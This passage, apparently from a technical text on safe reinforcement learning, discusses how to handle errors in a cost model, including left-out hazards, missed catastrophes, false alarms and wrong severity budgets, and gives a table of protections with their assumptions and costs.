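Caution doesn't reduce false alarms and usually adds to them. People can reduce them by checking the states that the cost model flags, which takes less work than looking for catastrophic states it missed because flagged states are plentiful.

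To handle errors of magnitude, designers need a range of plausible severities or a constraint that ignores severity, such as a chance constraint on any harm. None of the pessimistic methods is a dependable check on a wrong budget, because they all take the budget as given. Designers can lower the budget as a precaution, but to find the error they have to compare the rate of harm in independent records with the rate they meant to allow.

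| Error | Protection | What it assumes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard left out | Treat the written cost as evidence about the designers' intentions | The hazard was absent when they tried out the cost, and sensors can register it | Detours around harmless novelties |
| Hazard left out | Ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations | The mentor avoids the hazard, and the situation registers as unfamiliar | Staff time, especially with many dimensions |
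| Missed catastrophe | Use the highest of several cost estimates, or the bad end of a distribution | At least one model recognises the danger, or the distribution is wide there | More false alarms and less reward |
| False alarm | Have people check flagged states and retrain | The checkers are right, and the new labels cover the states the policy visits | Labelling time |
| Wrong magnitude | Plan for the worst plausible severity | The range includes the true severity | Lost reward when the harm is mild |
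| Wrong magnitude | Limit the probability of harm | The model detects the harm reliably | Mild and severe harm count the same |
| Wrong budget | Compare independent records of harm with the intended rate | The records are nearly complete | Long observation when harm is rare |
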